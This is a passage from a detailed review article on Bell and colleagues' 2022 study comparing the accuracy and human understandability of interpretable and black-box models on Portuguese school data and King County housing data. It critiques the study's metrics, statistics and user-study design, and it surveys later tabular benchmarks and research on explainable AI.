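# The 2022 study of accuracy and explainability in public-policy machine learning by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko, Nov and Stoyanovich

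## The dispute over accurate and understandable models, and what the study set out to test

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell, Ian René Solano-Kamaiko, Oded Nov and Julia Stoyanovich asked whether a machine-learning model that predicts well enough to guide public policy has to be hard for people to understand. They had in mind government work in which a model makes a prediction and a person then decides, such as a school administrator who assigns tutoring or a tax assessor who picks houses to inspect. They trained simple and complex models on one school task and one housing task, and tested how well 336 people who work in education or real estate understood them. They found that an accurate model does not have to be hard to understand, as neither test of understanding showed a statistically significant difference between the simple models and the complex ones.

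That result about people is the paper's main finding. The result about accuracy is secondary. The simple models came close to the complex ones on most measures, with one clear exception in housing. Summaries of the paper often reverse this emphasis. For instance, *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) cites it, along with two other papers, for the view that accuracy and explainability seldom conflict in practice and that designers should therefore prefer transparent models by default. Bell and colleagues set out to test that position and one other, and they rejected both. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) gets the emphasis right by leading with the finding that a model's type does not determine how explainable it is.

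All four authors were at New York University when the paper appeared. Stoyanovich directs the university's Center for Responsible AI and works on responsible data science, including fairness and data management. She also sat on the task force that examined how New York City's agencies use automated decision systems, according to NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations*.

### Two positions and the assumption they share

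Some people in machine learning hold that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so anyone who needs high accuracy has to accept a black box, a model too complex to read directly. For example, a simple formula might add the same amount to every student's risk for each absence. If absences do real harm only to students whose grades are already weak, the formula misses this, but a more flexible model can detect it.

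The statistician Leo Breiman gave the classic statement of the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he urged his colleagues to take up algorithmic models, which treat the process behind the data as unknown, and accepted that greater accuracy would mean less simplicity. "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors," he wrote (quoted in Rudin 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

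Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, applied the argument to government in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, published by Brookings in 2020. She wrote that many policy problems involve numerous interacting influences, and that a model for such problems will often be more useful the more of a black box it is. She argued that holding these systems accountable almost always means checking their results afterwards.

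Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a leading opponent of this view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin 2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, she called the idea that the trade-off is necessary a myth. Her claim is strongest for structured data, roughly tables whose columns mean something by themselves, such as age or number of absences. She argued that complex classifiers often perform no better than much simpler ones on such data once it is properly prepared. She also criticized a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that showed the trade-off as a smooth curve but was not based on data and had no units on its axes. She concluded that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, because these can often match the accuracy of black boxes on structured data and because she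 distrusted explanations attached to black boxes after training.

Some broader evidence supports Rudin. INSEAD's *AI can be both accurate and transparent* (2023) reports a test on nearly 100 datasets in which a more explainable model was no less accurate 70% of the time. In her 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin suggested that he had probably counted only the weakest simple models as simple, namely linear formulas and trees from his own 1984 algorithm, which does not search for the best possible tree.

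*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that the trade-off arises exactly when no model that predicts well enough is also interpretable. Breiman's side expects few or no models to meet both conditions on hard problems, while Rudin expects such models to exist for most problems with structured data. The two sides disagree mostly about which models predict well enough. Both decide in advance which models are interpretable based on their type, counting small decision trees and linear formulas but not random forests or neural networks.

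Bell and colleagues identified this shared assumption. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) states the usual grounds for it. Decision trees count as interpretable because they have a discrete structure and can be drawn, while the complex structure of a random forest makes its behaviour hard to understand even for experts in the subject. That reasoning does not depend on whether a teacher can use the drawing. Researchers also classify the types differently. *Machine Learning for Public Administration Research, with Application to Organizational Reputation* (2018) warns of the same trade-off, yet lists random forests among the highly interpretable "white box" methods.

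Rudin's own view was less crude than this assumption. She wrote that interpretability is specific to each domain and that an interpretable model should be useful to someone or fit what people already know about the subject. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue that a decision tree stays transparent however large it grows, but people stop being able to follow it. They add that even a small tree presupposes a reader who knows how trees work and what the data mean. Still, advice to use interpretable models helps only if the people who receive those models understand them better, and whether they do can be tested.

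### The basic terms, with one student as the example

A hypothetical student has 12 absences, one failed class and a first-year grade of 9 out of 20. The model has to predict whether she will fail her final year.

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. In this example, the first question is whether a student's first-year grade is below 10. This student's grade is, so the path leads to a second question, whether the student has more than 8 absences. The answer is yes again, and the branch ends in the prediction "fail". Anyone can follow the path if the tree is small.

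A linear formula multiplies each feature (each input column) by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose the formula is

risk = 0.90 − 0.05 × grade + 0.01 × absences + 0.10 × failed classes.

For this student, the total is 0.90 − 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.67. This is above the cut-off of 0.50, so the model again predicts "fail". The weights show whether each feature raises or lowers the total, but comparing their sizes takes care because grades and absences are measured in different units.

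A random forest combines hundreds of decision trees. To make the trees differ, the algorithm grows each one from a different random sample of the student records and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each question. If 350 of 500 trees predict failure, the forest's output is 0.70. A person can read any single tree but can't keep all 500 in mind, so most researchers class the forest as a black box.

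One way to describe a random forest without reading its trees is global feature importance, which ranks the features by how much they matter to the model across all students. A common way to compute it is to shuffle one column, such as grades, among the students and measure how much worse the predictions become. The resulting list is the same for every student.

SHAP is a post-hoc method, meaning that it works on a model after training, and it concerns one prediction at a time. It starts from a baseline, the model's average output, and gives each feature a contribution, positive or negative, so that the baseline and the contributions add up exactly to the prediction. If the average risk is 0.22, the forest's 0.70 for this student might break down as

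0.22 (baseline) + 0.30 (grade) + 0.13 (absences) + 0.05 (failed class) = 0.70.

The method for calculating the contributions comes from cooperative game theory, where it was developed to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. To calculate the contribution of a student's absences, SHAP starts at the baseline, fills in the student's features one by one, and records how much the prediction changes when absences are added. That change depends on which features were added earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. Three features have only six possible orders, but 33 features have far too many to try, so software relies on shortcuts.

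SHAP thus gives a local explanation. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) describes local explanations in public policy as a way to show which factors affected one individual's risk score. Local and global explanations can differ. For a student with good grades and 40 absences, absences might top the SHAP list even though grades rank first globally.

The paper's central distinction is between interpretability and explainability. Bell and colleagues treat interpretability as a property of a class of models. Trees, linear models and lists of rules have it, and random forests lack it. Explainability is the extent to which a person can accurately predict and understand what a model outputs, a definition they adapted from Tim Miller's work on how people explain things to one another. One checks interpretability by looking at the model and explainability by testing people. A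 random forest can therefore be explainable without being interpretable, if people can tell what it will output without knowing how it produces that output.

The two sides of the dispute use the word "explainable" differently. For Rudin, "explainable" machine learning means building a second model to explain a black box, a practice she wants people to give up. In the 2022 study, the word is neutral and applies to every type of model.

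The authors had hoped to quantify the trade-off with a guideline stating that X% more explainability means Y% less accuracy. To measure explainability as a number, they used two tasks with right and wrong answers. Participants had to predict the model's output for a single student or house, and name the feature that had the most influence on the model's predictions overall. A questionnaire added two more measures, how well people felt they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

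### The school task and the housing task

Bell and colleagues chose public policy because three of its features are relevant to the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. An operator, such as an official, teacher or assessor, almost always sees the prediction, makes the final decision and has to answer for it. The law increasingly requires transparency. Resources are also limited, so a model's usefulness often depends on whether it puts the right cases at the top of the list, which may not be clear from its overall accuracy.

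The school data cover 1,044 Portuguese students in the 2005–06 school year, with 33 features that include earlier grades, absences, the mother's education and the quality of family relationships. The model predicts whether a student will fail, which the authors define as a final-year grade of 10 or lower. Teachers and school administrators operate the model, and students at high risk get extra tutoring, with places for up to 25% of students, or about 260. The authors disclose that the columns for absences and failures add up all three school years, including the one whose result the model has to predict, so the input contains part of the answer. They could not separate the years and kept the columns, arguing that this leak helps simple and complex models alike. That seems reasonable for comparing model types, but it makes the task easier than the one a real school would face.

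The housing data cover 21,613 sales in King County, Washington, between May 2014 and May 2015, with 20 features such as living area, the grade of the house and its view. Homeowners in the county pay tax based on the market value of their homes, and assessors cannot visit every house. The model predicts whether a house would sell for at least $645,000, a price that about a quarter of the houses reach, and assessors can inspect up to 25% of them. Before training the final models, the authors dropped ten records with apparent typing errors, including a house with 33 bedrooms. They also removed the zip codes, which were the most important features in early runs. Zip codes in the United States correlate strongly with race, and using them to set taxes comes close to redlining, the practice of treating people differently by neighbourhood that the Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed. The authors also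 removed them because an operator who does not know the particular zip codes cannot apply any expertise to them. Leaving out the strongest predictor very probably made the housing models less accurate.

The study leaves out criminal justice, although much of the dispute developed around it. Bell and colleagues considered only problems for which they thought it would be ethical to use a carefully designed and validated model, so they excluded predictions of reoffending, such as those of the COMPAS system in American courts. COMPAS is one of Rudin's main examples, so the study does not test her case in the setting where she made it most strongly.

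The study used only tabular data because such data is common in public-policy work. At least three quarters of the roughly 80 projects that Data Science for Social Good lists on its website used tables. The restriction also means that the study compares accuracy on the kind of data most favourable to Rudin's position, since she never denied that neural networks bring large gains in work with images.

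## How accurate the simple and complex models were

In both tasks, the best simple model classified 88% of cases correctly and the best complex model 89%. By the paper's figures, complex models had a large advantage only in choosing which houses to inspect. On the best complex model's list, 85% of the houses were above the price line, compared with 78% for the best simple model. Other numbers in the same table suggest that the real gap was about 3 percentage points, not 7.

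### How the authors trained the models

Bell and colleagues trained seven types of model on each dataset, plus a baseline that ignores the features. The three black boxes, which all combine many decision trees, were the random forest, extra trees and XGBoost. Extra trees is a variant of the random forest that randomly picks the cut-offs it uses to split the data. XGBoost builds trees one after another so that each corrects the earlier trees' errors.

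The four interpretable types were the decision tree and three kinds of linear formula. Ridge and Lasso both penalize large weights during training, and Lasso can drop a feature by setting its weight to exactly zero. Logistic regression converts the formula's total into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers chose these types because they are common in public-policy work.

Each type of model has settings that someone must choose before training, such as how deep a tree may grow. The researchers tried many combinations and judged them by cross-validation, which involves splitting the records into several parts, training on all but one, testing on the part left out, and repeating until every part has been used for testing. The scores therefore reflect performance on cases the model had not seen. The researchers also repeated the process with other random seeds and ways of splitting the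 data, but did not publish how much the scores varied between runs.

The leaked columns in the school data raised every model's score, while removing zip codes probably lowered the housing scores. The leak could also hide a difference between simple and complex models. If one column contains much of the answer, a simple formula can use it about as well as a random forest can.

### The scores on both tasks

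Three of the paper's seven metrics matter most here. The accuracy score is the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly. The other two concern the quarter of cases that the model ranks highest. Precision at 25% is the share of these cases that are actually positive, meaning students who fail or houses above the price line. Recall at 25% is the share of all actually positive cases that are in that quarter.

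| Model | School: accuracy | School: precision at 25% | School: recall at 25% | Housing: accuracy | Housing: precision at 25% | Housing: recall at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Extra trees (black box) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
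| Ridge | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Lasso | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Baseline | 0.77 | 0.20 | – | 0.75 | 0.20 | – |

In the school task, XGBoost and logistic regression performed almost equally well. A difference of 0.01 in the accuracy score is about ten students out of 1,044, and the standard error of a precision near 0.70 is almost 0.03 for a tutoring list of 261 students. The decision tree did worse: of the approximately 240 students who failed, its list would include roughly 137, compared with about 190 for either XGBoost or Ridge. Choosing among interpretable models therefore mattered far more in this task than choosing between an interpretable model and a black box.

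The accuracy score makes all the models look better than they are. A model that predicted "below the line" for every house would be right about 75% of the time, because that share of the houses is below it, but would be useless to an assessor. The score also gives every case equal weight, even though confusing two cheap houses near the bottom of the ranking has no consequences, while putting a cheap house near the top sends someone on a wasted visit. Bell and his colleagues therefore treated precision at 25% as the most relevant metric for policy.

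A tighter budget would have made the choice of model less important. A list of 100 houses out of 1,000 can contain at most 100 of the 250 expensive ones, so recall at 10% cannot exceed 0.40. The black boxes reached 0.38, the linear formulas 0.37 and the decision tree 0.34.

Bell and colleagues concluded from the housing result that black boxes appeared to do better on metrics tied to limited resources. The main evidence for this is XGBoost's precision of 0.85 in housing. The school results don't support it, because the best interpretable model there equalled or beat the best black box on three of the four such metrics and trailed by 0.01 on the fourth.

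### Why the housing gap is probably smaller than 7 points

Suppose 250 of 1,000 houses are above the price line, and assessors inspect the 250 houses that a model picks. XGBoost, the black-box model, has a precision of 0.85, so about 213 of its picks would be above the line, compared with 195 for the decision tree, which has a precision of 0.78. Using XGBoost would avoid about 18 wasted visits.

XGBoost's recall was 77%, which means it found about 193 of the 250 expensive houses. But this figure and the earlier 213 both count the expensive houses on the list, so they can't both be right.

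The general rule follows from the definitions. Let *k* be the share of cases on the list and *b* the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive. Among *N* cases, with *T* true positives on the list,

precision at *k* = *T* / (*k* × *N*) and recall at *k* = *T* / (*b* × *N*).

Multiplying the first by *k* and the second by *b* gives *T* / *N* both times, so

precision at *k* × *k* = recall at *k* × *b*.

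In housing, *k* is 25%, and the baseline's accuracy of 0.75 implies that *b* is also about 25%, so precision and recall should be nearly equal. They differ by at most 0.01 for five of the seven models, but by 0.08 for XGBoost (0.85 and 0.77) and the decision tree (0.78 and 0.70).

The accuracy scores suggest that recall is the correct figure. If XGBoost's list of 250 held 213 expensive houses, as its precision implies, it would include 37 cheap ones and miss 37 expensive ones. Calling every house on the list expensive and every other house not would then be right about 92.5% of the time, but XGBoost's accuracy score was 89%. With the 193 expensive houses implied by its recall, the same calculation gives 88.5%. For the decision tree, precision implies an accuracy of 89% and recall implies 85%, while the actual score was 86%. A badly placed cut-off could explain why one model scored below the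 accuracy its precision implies, but the recall figures fit both models without assuming one.

The best black box has a recall of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the best interpretable model. That gap of 0.03 is about 8 houses in the example, instead of 18. The decision tree also drops from the best interpretable model to the worst on recall.

Bell and colleagues do not comment on the mismatch. Tied scores are one possible cause. A decision tree gives the same score to every house that ends in the same branch, and if the software left out a tied group at the edge of the list, the list would be too short, which would raise precision and lower recall. A list of about 225 houses instead of 250 would produce the published numbers for both models, though ties on that scale are less likely with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees. The paper also defines precision oddly, as true positives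 "out of all predicted positives among the top 25%", which could mean that only part of the list was counted. However, that definition should have affected more than two models if it was applied to all of them. A misprint in the final table is unlikely, because the averages printed below agree with the individual figures. The released code should show the cause.

In the school data, the rule fails for XGBoost, logistic regression and the decision tree, whose precision is again too high for their recall. This hardly affects the comparison between simple and complex models, because the best model of each kind is among those with inflated figures. XGBoost's recall is only slightly higher than Ridge's, at 0.80 compared with 0.79.

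### The models that participants saw

Bell and colleagues showed survey participants a random forest, a decision tree and a linear formula (Ridge for the school task, Lasso for housing). They write that they selected these models by precision at 25%, but XGBoost scored higher than the random forest on that metric in both domains, and logistic regression scored higher than both Ridge and Lasso. They don't explain why they left out XGBoost and logistic regression.

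Bell and colleagues claim that black boxes can be both the most accurate and the most explainable models, based on a chart that plots precision at 25% against how well people predicted the model's output. They do not state which black box supplied the precision values. If it was XGBoost, the chart combines the accuracy of one model with people's understanding of another. If it was the random forest, the accuracy advantage largely disappears, because its precision equals that of Ridge in the school task (0.70) and that of the decision tree in housing (0.78). The forest does have a modest lead in housing on recall, with 0.77 against 0.74 for Lasso and 0.70 for the tree, but this is a much weaker reason to prefer it there than XGBoost's 0.85 would suggest.

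### Results on other datasets

Two datasets are too few to establish how often simple models match the accuracy of black boxes. INSEAD publicized a much larger test, a joint project with the University of Antwerp on nearly 100 datasets, but published accounts of the results conflict. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* also reports that simple models involved no loss of accuracy on 70% of the datasets. In the researchers' academic paper, however, the best black box outperformed the best simple model on 68.89% of 90 datasets. The popular version may count very small losses as no loss, or someone may have reversed the figure. Either way, the 70% figure is poor evidence that simple models usually match black boxes.

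In the academic paper, the gap between black-box and simple models was small for most datasets and very large for a few. On a few others, the simple models did much better. Black boxes had the largest advantage where a straight-line boundary separated the two classes badly, and a smaller one where the data were noisy. The comparison also put simple models at a disadvantage by limiting them to seven rules, branch endings or weights. Bell and colleagues describe no such limit for their own models.

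The results in *XNNTab* (2025) are similarly uneven. On five of its seven datasets, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree scored within 0.05 of XGBoost on F1, which combines precision and recall. On the other two, XGBoost scored 0.10 and 0.19 higher.

Newer work suggests that part of the gap comes from using a linear model, not from using a readable one. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared black boxes with a linear model and an additive spline model, which replaces each feature's fixed weight with a curve and adds up the results. The tenth absence can then count for more than the first, and a reader can still look at each curve separately. Accuracy, measured by AUC, averaged 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.900 for the additive model and 0.883 for the linear model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random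 positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Curves thus closed half the gap. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions between features, such as absences harming only students with weak grades. Their study used 13 datasets, but AUC applies only to the eight with a yes-or-no outcome. The black-box figure is an average of four model types, so the best black box on each dataset probably scored higher.

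These values are not comparable with the AUC figures that Bell and colleagues published, in which logistic regression narrowly beats every black-box model in both domains. Most of those figures appear to be calculated from the models' yes-or-no answers instead of their rankings. For example, the published AUC for the housing random forest is 0.83, but its recall at 10% and 25% implies an AUC of about 0.86, even if it had ordered the houses at random within each band.

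### Where the gap stands in 2026

The most informative current evidence comes from public leaderboards that run many methods on the same datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the October 2026 standings of two of them, TabArena and BeyondArena. Both use Elo ratings, as in chess. A method gains points by beating others, and one with a 100-point lead over another should beat it on about 64% of datasets. Ratings can't be compared between the two leaderboards. The shortfall in the table is the average gap, in percent, between a method and the best one on each dataset.

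| Method | TabArena rating (38 yes-or-no or category tasks) | TabArena shortfall | BeyondArena rating (98 such tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (pretrained) | 1,929 | 4% | 1,288 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,845 | 9% | 1,377 |
| XGBoost | 1,340 | 20% | 1,090 |
| EBM (additive) | 1,268 | 23% | – |
| Extra trees | 1,183 | 25% | 960 |
| Random forest | 1,151 | 26% | 940 |
| Linear model | 1,027 | 33% | 918 |

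The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern additive model that can also include interactions between features. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) uses it as a standard interpretable baseline. On TabArena, EBM ranks above the random forest and extra trees, two of the three black boxes in the 2022 study, and XGBoost should beat it on only about 60% of datasets. Linear models do worse on TabArena but come close to the random forest on BeyondArena, which includes tests on later data and on groups absent from training. An agency faces a similar problem when it trains a model on past students and applies it to new ones.

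These results depend on the question having a yes-or-no or category answer. On TabArena's 13 tasks where the answer is a number, EBM falls to 1,105, against 1,422 for XGBoost, and the linear model falls to 397. Bell and colleagues turned house prices into a yes-or-no question. If they had used the models to estimate the price itself, which is what the county taxes, the simple models might well have fallen further behind.

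The largest change since 2022 is the arrival of pretrained tabular models. Developers train these neural networks in advance on huge numbers of tables, often synthetic ones. The network then uses the labelled records of a new table as examples to predict the remaining cases, without further training. The version that Cheng and colleagues built has about 29 million parameters, so nobody can read it as they would a small decision tree.

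These models took the lead only recently. In *TabArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the boosted-tree system LightGBM was 37 points behind a leading neural network. By October 2026, LightGBM was almost 550 points behind the top pretrained model. Based on the ratings in the table, LimiX-2 should beat XGBoost on about 97% of TabArena's classification datasets and EBM on slightly more.

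Bell and colleagues did not test pretrained models of this kind, so the near-tie they found is between simple models and older black-box models. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a pretrained model also ranks first on TabArena's 36 smallest datasets, which have between 500 and 10,000 training records and are similar in size to the Portuguese school data.

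## How well people understood the models

Participants in Bell and colleagues' experiment understood the black-box and interpretable models about equally well, but found the black-box models less confusing. However, the results depended heavily on what each system displayed, and the tests were simpler than the decisions real operators make.

### What participants saw and did

Bell and colleagues recruited 168 U.S. residents for each domain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The school group worked in primary or secondary education, and the housing group worked in real estate rental and leasing. The results cover 160 people per domain, and the researchers do not explain what happened to the other eight in each.

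Each participant used two systems, one black-box and one interpretable, in random order. Both opened with an overview of the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, and its global feature importance. The rest of the display depended on the system:

- The decision tree came with a diagram of the tree.
- The linear formula came with its weights and the cut-off for a positive prediction.
- One black-box system came with SHAP diagrams, which break down a single prediction by feature.
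- The other black-box system came with nothing more.

Both black-box systems used the same random forest. Of the four systems, even the one with the least explanation showed participants which features mattered most to the model, so the study did not test a black box that gives its users only a score.

For each system, participants did two tasks. In the output-prediction task, they saw the profile of one student or house and predicted how the model would classify it. In the top-feature task, they saw another profile along with the model's output, and picked which of five features was most important in the model overall. They then rated eight statements on a five-point scale, five about how well they understood the system and three about how confusing it was. The survey questions took about nine minutes on average in the school group and ten in the housing group.

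### The interpretable and black-box models compared

| Measure | School: p-value | Housing: p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Top feature | 0.087 | 0.108 |
| Felt they understood the system | 0.094 | 0.014 (interpretable models lower) |
| Found the system confusing | 0.004 (interpretable models higher) | below 0.001 (interpretable models higher) |

Neither task showed a significant difference in either domain at the usual threshold of 0.05. Bell and colleagues write that they found no significant difference on any of their four measures, but their table shows significant differences in the ratings. Participants found the interpretable systems more confusing in both domains, and in housing they also felt they understood them less. Both results on confusion remain significant after a strict correction for running eight tests.

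The researchers analyzed the tasks with McNemar's test, which counts only the people who were right with one kind of model and wrong with the other. The published statistics imply that, on output prediction, 20 people were right with only one kind and 13 with only the other. If both kinds were equally easy to predict, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time (p = 0.296). The figures are identical in both domains, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

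The p-value for the top-feature task in housing does not fit the published answers. House grade appears to be the correct answer, because it is the only one of the five options that matches the paper's description of the results, in which the tree did worst and the linear formula and SHAP did well. On that basis, 120 of 160 people were right with a black box and 91 with an interpretable model, a gap of 29. But the published test result implies a gap of only 11. Even if the tree's most important feature differed from the other models', the gap would be at least 19.

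Either the answer counts or the test result must therefore be wrong. If the counts are right and house grade was the correct answer throughout, the p-value is below 0.01 no matter how the individual answers pair up. In that case, people did significantly better with black boxes on this task, mainly because so few answered correctly about the tree.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

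Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never evidence for it. In the school survey's top-feature task, for example, 147 of 160 people answered correctly with a black box, compared with 137 with an interpretable model. The gap is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true gaps that fit the data) from about zero to 13 points in favour of the black boxes. If a study twice as large had found the same proportions, the p-value would have been about 0.01 instead of 0.087.

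Showing that two things are practically equal requires a different test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends that researchers decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction. Bell and colleagues did not do this. If the smallest difference that matters is 10 percentage points, the school result on top features and the results on output prediction would both fail the test, though the output prediction results come close to passing.

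The data are better evidence on whether interpretable models are *easier* to understand, as their advocates assume. On output prediction, the split of 20 to 13 is a gap of about 4 points, which favours the black boxes according to the paper's chart. On that reading, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points in favour of the black boxes to 3 points in favour of the interpretable models. A large advantage for interpretable models on this task is therefore unlikely, but a moderate advantage for black boxes remains possible.

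### Results for each of the four systems

Comparing the two classes hides large differences within them. The table compares each system with the decision tree on output prediction, a task for which Bell and colleagues published test results but no exact scores in their tables. For the top-feature task, it gives the share of people who answered correctly, counting house grade as the correct answer in housing.

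| System | School: output prediction | Housing: output prediction | School: top feature | Housing: top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | – | – | 78% (65 of 83) | 26% (20 of 76) |
| Linear formula | Lower (p = 0.099) | Lower (p = 0.002) | 94% (72 of 77) | 85% (71 of 84) |
| Black box without SHAP | Higher (p = 0.102) | Lower (p < 0.001) | 87% (60 of 69) | 63% (45 of 72) |
| Black box with SHAP | Lower (p = 0.185) | Higher (p = 0.092) | 96% (87 of 91) | 85% (75 of 88) |

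The paper's introduction overstates the results when it says that black boxes, with and without SHAP, led to the best performance on both tasks in both domains. On output prediction, neither black-box system significantly beat the decision tree, and in housing, people who saw the black box without SHAP did significantly worse than those who saw the tree.

The two classes of model nearly tied in housing because each combined a good result with a bad one. People predicted the output relatively well with the tree or with SHAP, and relatively badly with the formula or the bare black box. The two black-box systems ran on the same forest, so the difference between them must come from the display. This supports the paper's main claim, that a model's type does not determine how well people understand it, better than the non-significant averages do.

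The best display also depended on the task. The tree was better than the formula for predicting a house's price class but far worse for finding the top feature. Bell and colleagues attribute the formula's poor showing on price prediction to the fact that its weights describe the whole model, while participants had to think about one case. However, participants could have calculated the exact answer from the formula and its cut-off, so many probably did not do the arithmetic.

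### Does extra information confuse people?

Bell and colleagues give two reasons why the interpretable models did no better. One is information overload: a diagram or formula gives people more to take in, which can confuse them. To test this, they compared the school participants who rated the system most confusing with those who rated it least confusing. The more confused group was substantially worse at predicting the system's output, except with the black box without SHAP, where even confused people did well.

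This comparison cannot show that confusion caused the mistakes. Participants rated their confusion after doing the tasks, so some may have reported confusion because they had struggled. People who were in a hurry or uneasy with numbers might also have done badly and felt confused, whatever the screen displayed. The groups were small, with 14 to 41 people each, and the exception comes from a group of 14. If 11 of those 14 had answered correctly, for example, the true rate could be from about 50% to 95%.

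In the school survey, the linear formula confused 53% of the people who saw it, compared with 38% for the black box with SHAP, 27% for the tree and 20% for the black box without SHAP. The interpretable models were more confusing on average because of the formula.

Comparing the two black-box systems is a better test of information overload, because both used the same model but one displayed more information. The school survey results partly fit the theory. People who saw SHAP were confused more often and apparently did worse at predicting the model's output, though they did better on the top-feature task.

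In housing, by contrast, people who saw SHAP did much better on output prediction than those who saw the bare black box, and better on the top-feature task as well. They also found their system significantly less confusing than the tree, while the bare black box was about as confusing as the tree. The amount of information therefore cannot fully explain how well people understood the models. Bell and colleagues conclude that more information helps only when it does not confuse people, but a designer cannot tell from this in advance which kind of information will be confusing.

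### Do people misread tree diagrams?

The other reason Bell and colleagues give is that people misread tree diagrams. Participants often assumed that the most important feature was the one in the tree's first question (the root), or picked a feature from the end of a branch. They did so even though the overview had identified the most important features.

The housing answers show that the diagram influenced people. Of those who saw the tree, 71% named the size of the living area or the size of the house above ground, compared with 13% of those who saw one of the other three systems. But the explanation is imprecise because it covers both the top and the bottom of the tree. Many of a small tree's features appear in one of those places, so most wrong answers would fit the explanation. A better test would compare a tree whose root is the most important feature with one whose root is not.

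The feature at the root of the tree is not always the most important, even though every case passes through the root, because another feature can appear at several points in the tree. Suppose the root question, about living area, improves the model's sorting of houses by 40 units. If three later questions about house grade improve it by 20, 15 and 15 units, house grade contributes 50 units in total and ranks above living area.

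That ranking depends on adding up the improvements, which is only one way to measure importance. Google's *Variable importances*, a guide for developers, also lists the number of questions that use a feature and how close to the top the feature first appears. The root of a single tree always ranks first by that last measure. A participant who chose the root was therefore using a reasonable idea of importance, though not the one in the overview.

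### What the two tasks measured

Participants could read the answer to the top-feature task off the screen. In the sample screens, which are from the black box without SHAP, more important features had darker rows, and participants had been told what the shading meant. All four systems also gave feature importance in their overviews, so people could answer without understanding the tree, formula or SHAP diagram. The task mostly measured whether the rest of the display distracted them from information they already had.

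The question's wording also caused errors, because participants saw one student or house but had to name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people answered for the individual case instead, so the scores probably understate how well people understood the models. This mistake could have raised SHAP's scores, though, because the top feature in its diagrams was almost always the top feature overall.

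Other research has found similar misunderstandings. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 people true explanations of a decision tree or a logistic regression and asked them to judge statements about the model. For some statements, the correct answer was that the explanation did not contain the information. People often drew conclusions about the whole model from one case, or about one case from the whole model. They did this most with the formats they found easiest, including feature importance charts. Such a chart can show that body mass index matters to a diabetes prediction, but not whether a higher value raises the risk.

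Output prediction is a better test, but people can succeed at it without understanding the model. A teacher who knows nothing about the model can still guess that it will flag a student with poor grades. Guessing whether a house would sell for more than $645,000 is harder. This could explain why the black box without SHAP did well in the school survey and badly in the housing survey.

In a trial run with housing data for *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) found that participants relied on what they already thought about features such as the crime rate instead of using the explanation, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. Bell and colleagues kept the real names, which is closer to how an operator would work but makes it difficult to separate understanding of the model from knowledge of schools or houses. This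 also weakens their conclusion that people can understand what a model does without knowing how it works, much as they can use a television without knowing how it produces a picture.

Each person also did each task only once per system, and the researchers used only four profiles. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so one answer is weak evidence of what that person understood. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), each participant predicted the model's output 20 times. The paper defends such tasks as a minimal test of an explanation, but accepts that the results may not carry over to decisions people make with a model's help. The choice of profiles could also matter, because Jalali and colleagues found that people understood SHAP significantly less well for cases near the model's cut-off.

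### Predicting a model and working with one

Operators have to decide whether to follow a model's prediction, not guess what it will be. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from tasks where people guess the prediction hold for tasks where they decide whether to follow it.

They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that decided whether the fat content of each meal was above a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content, but not the AI's answer, which they had to predict. In another, 102 people had to judge the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

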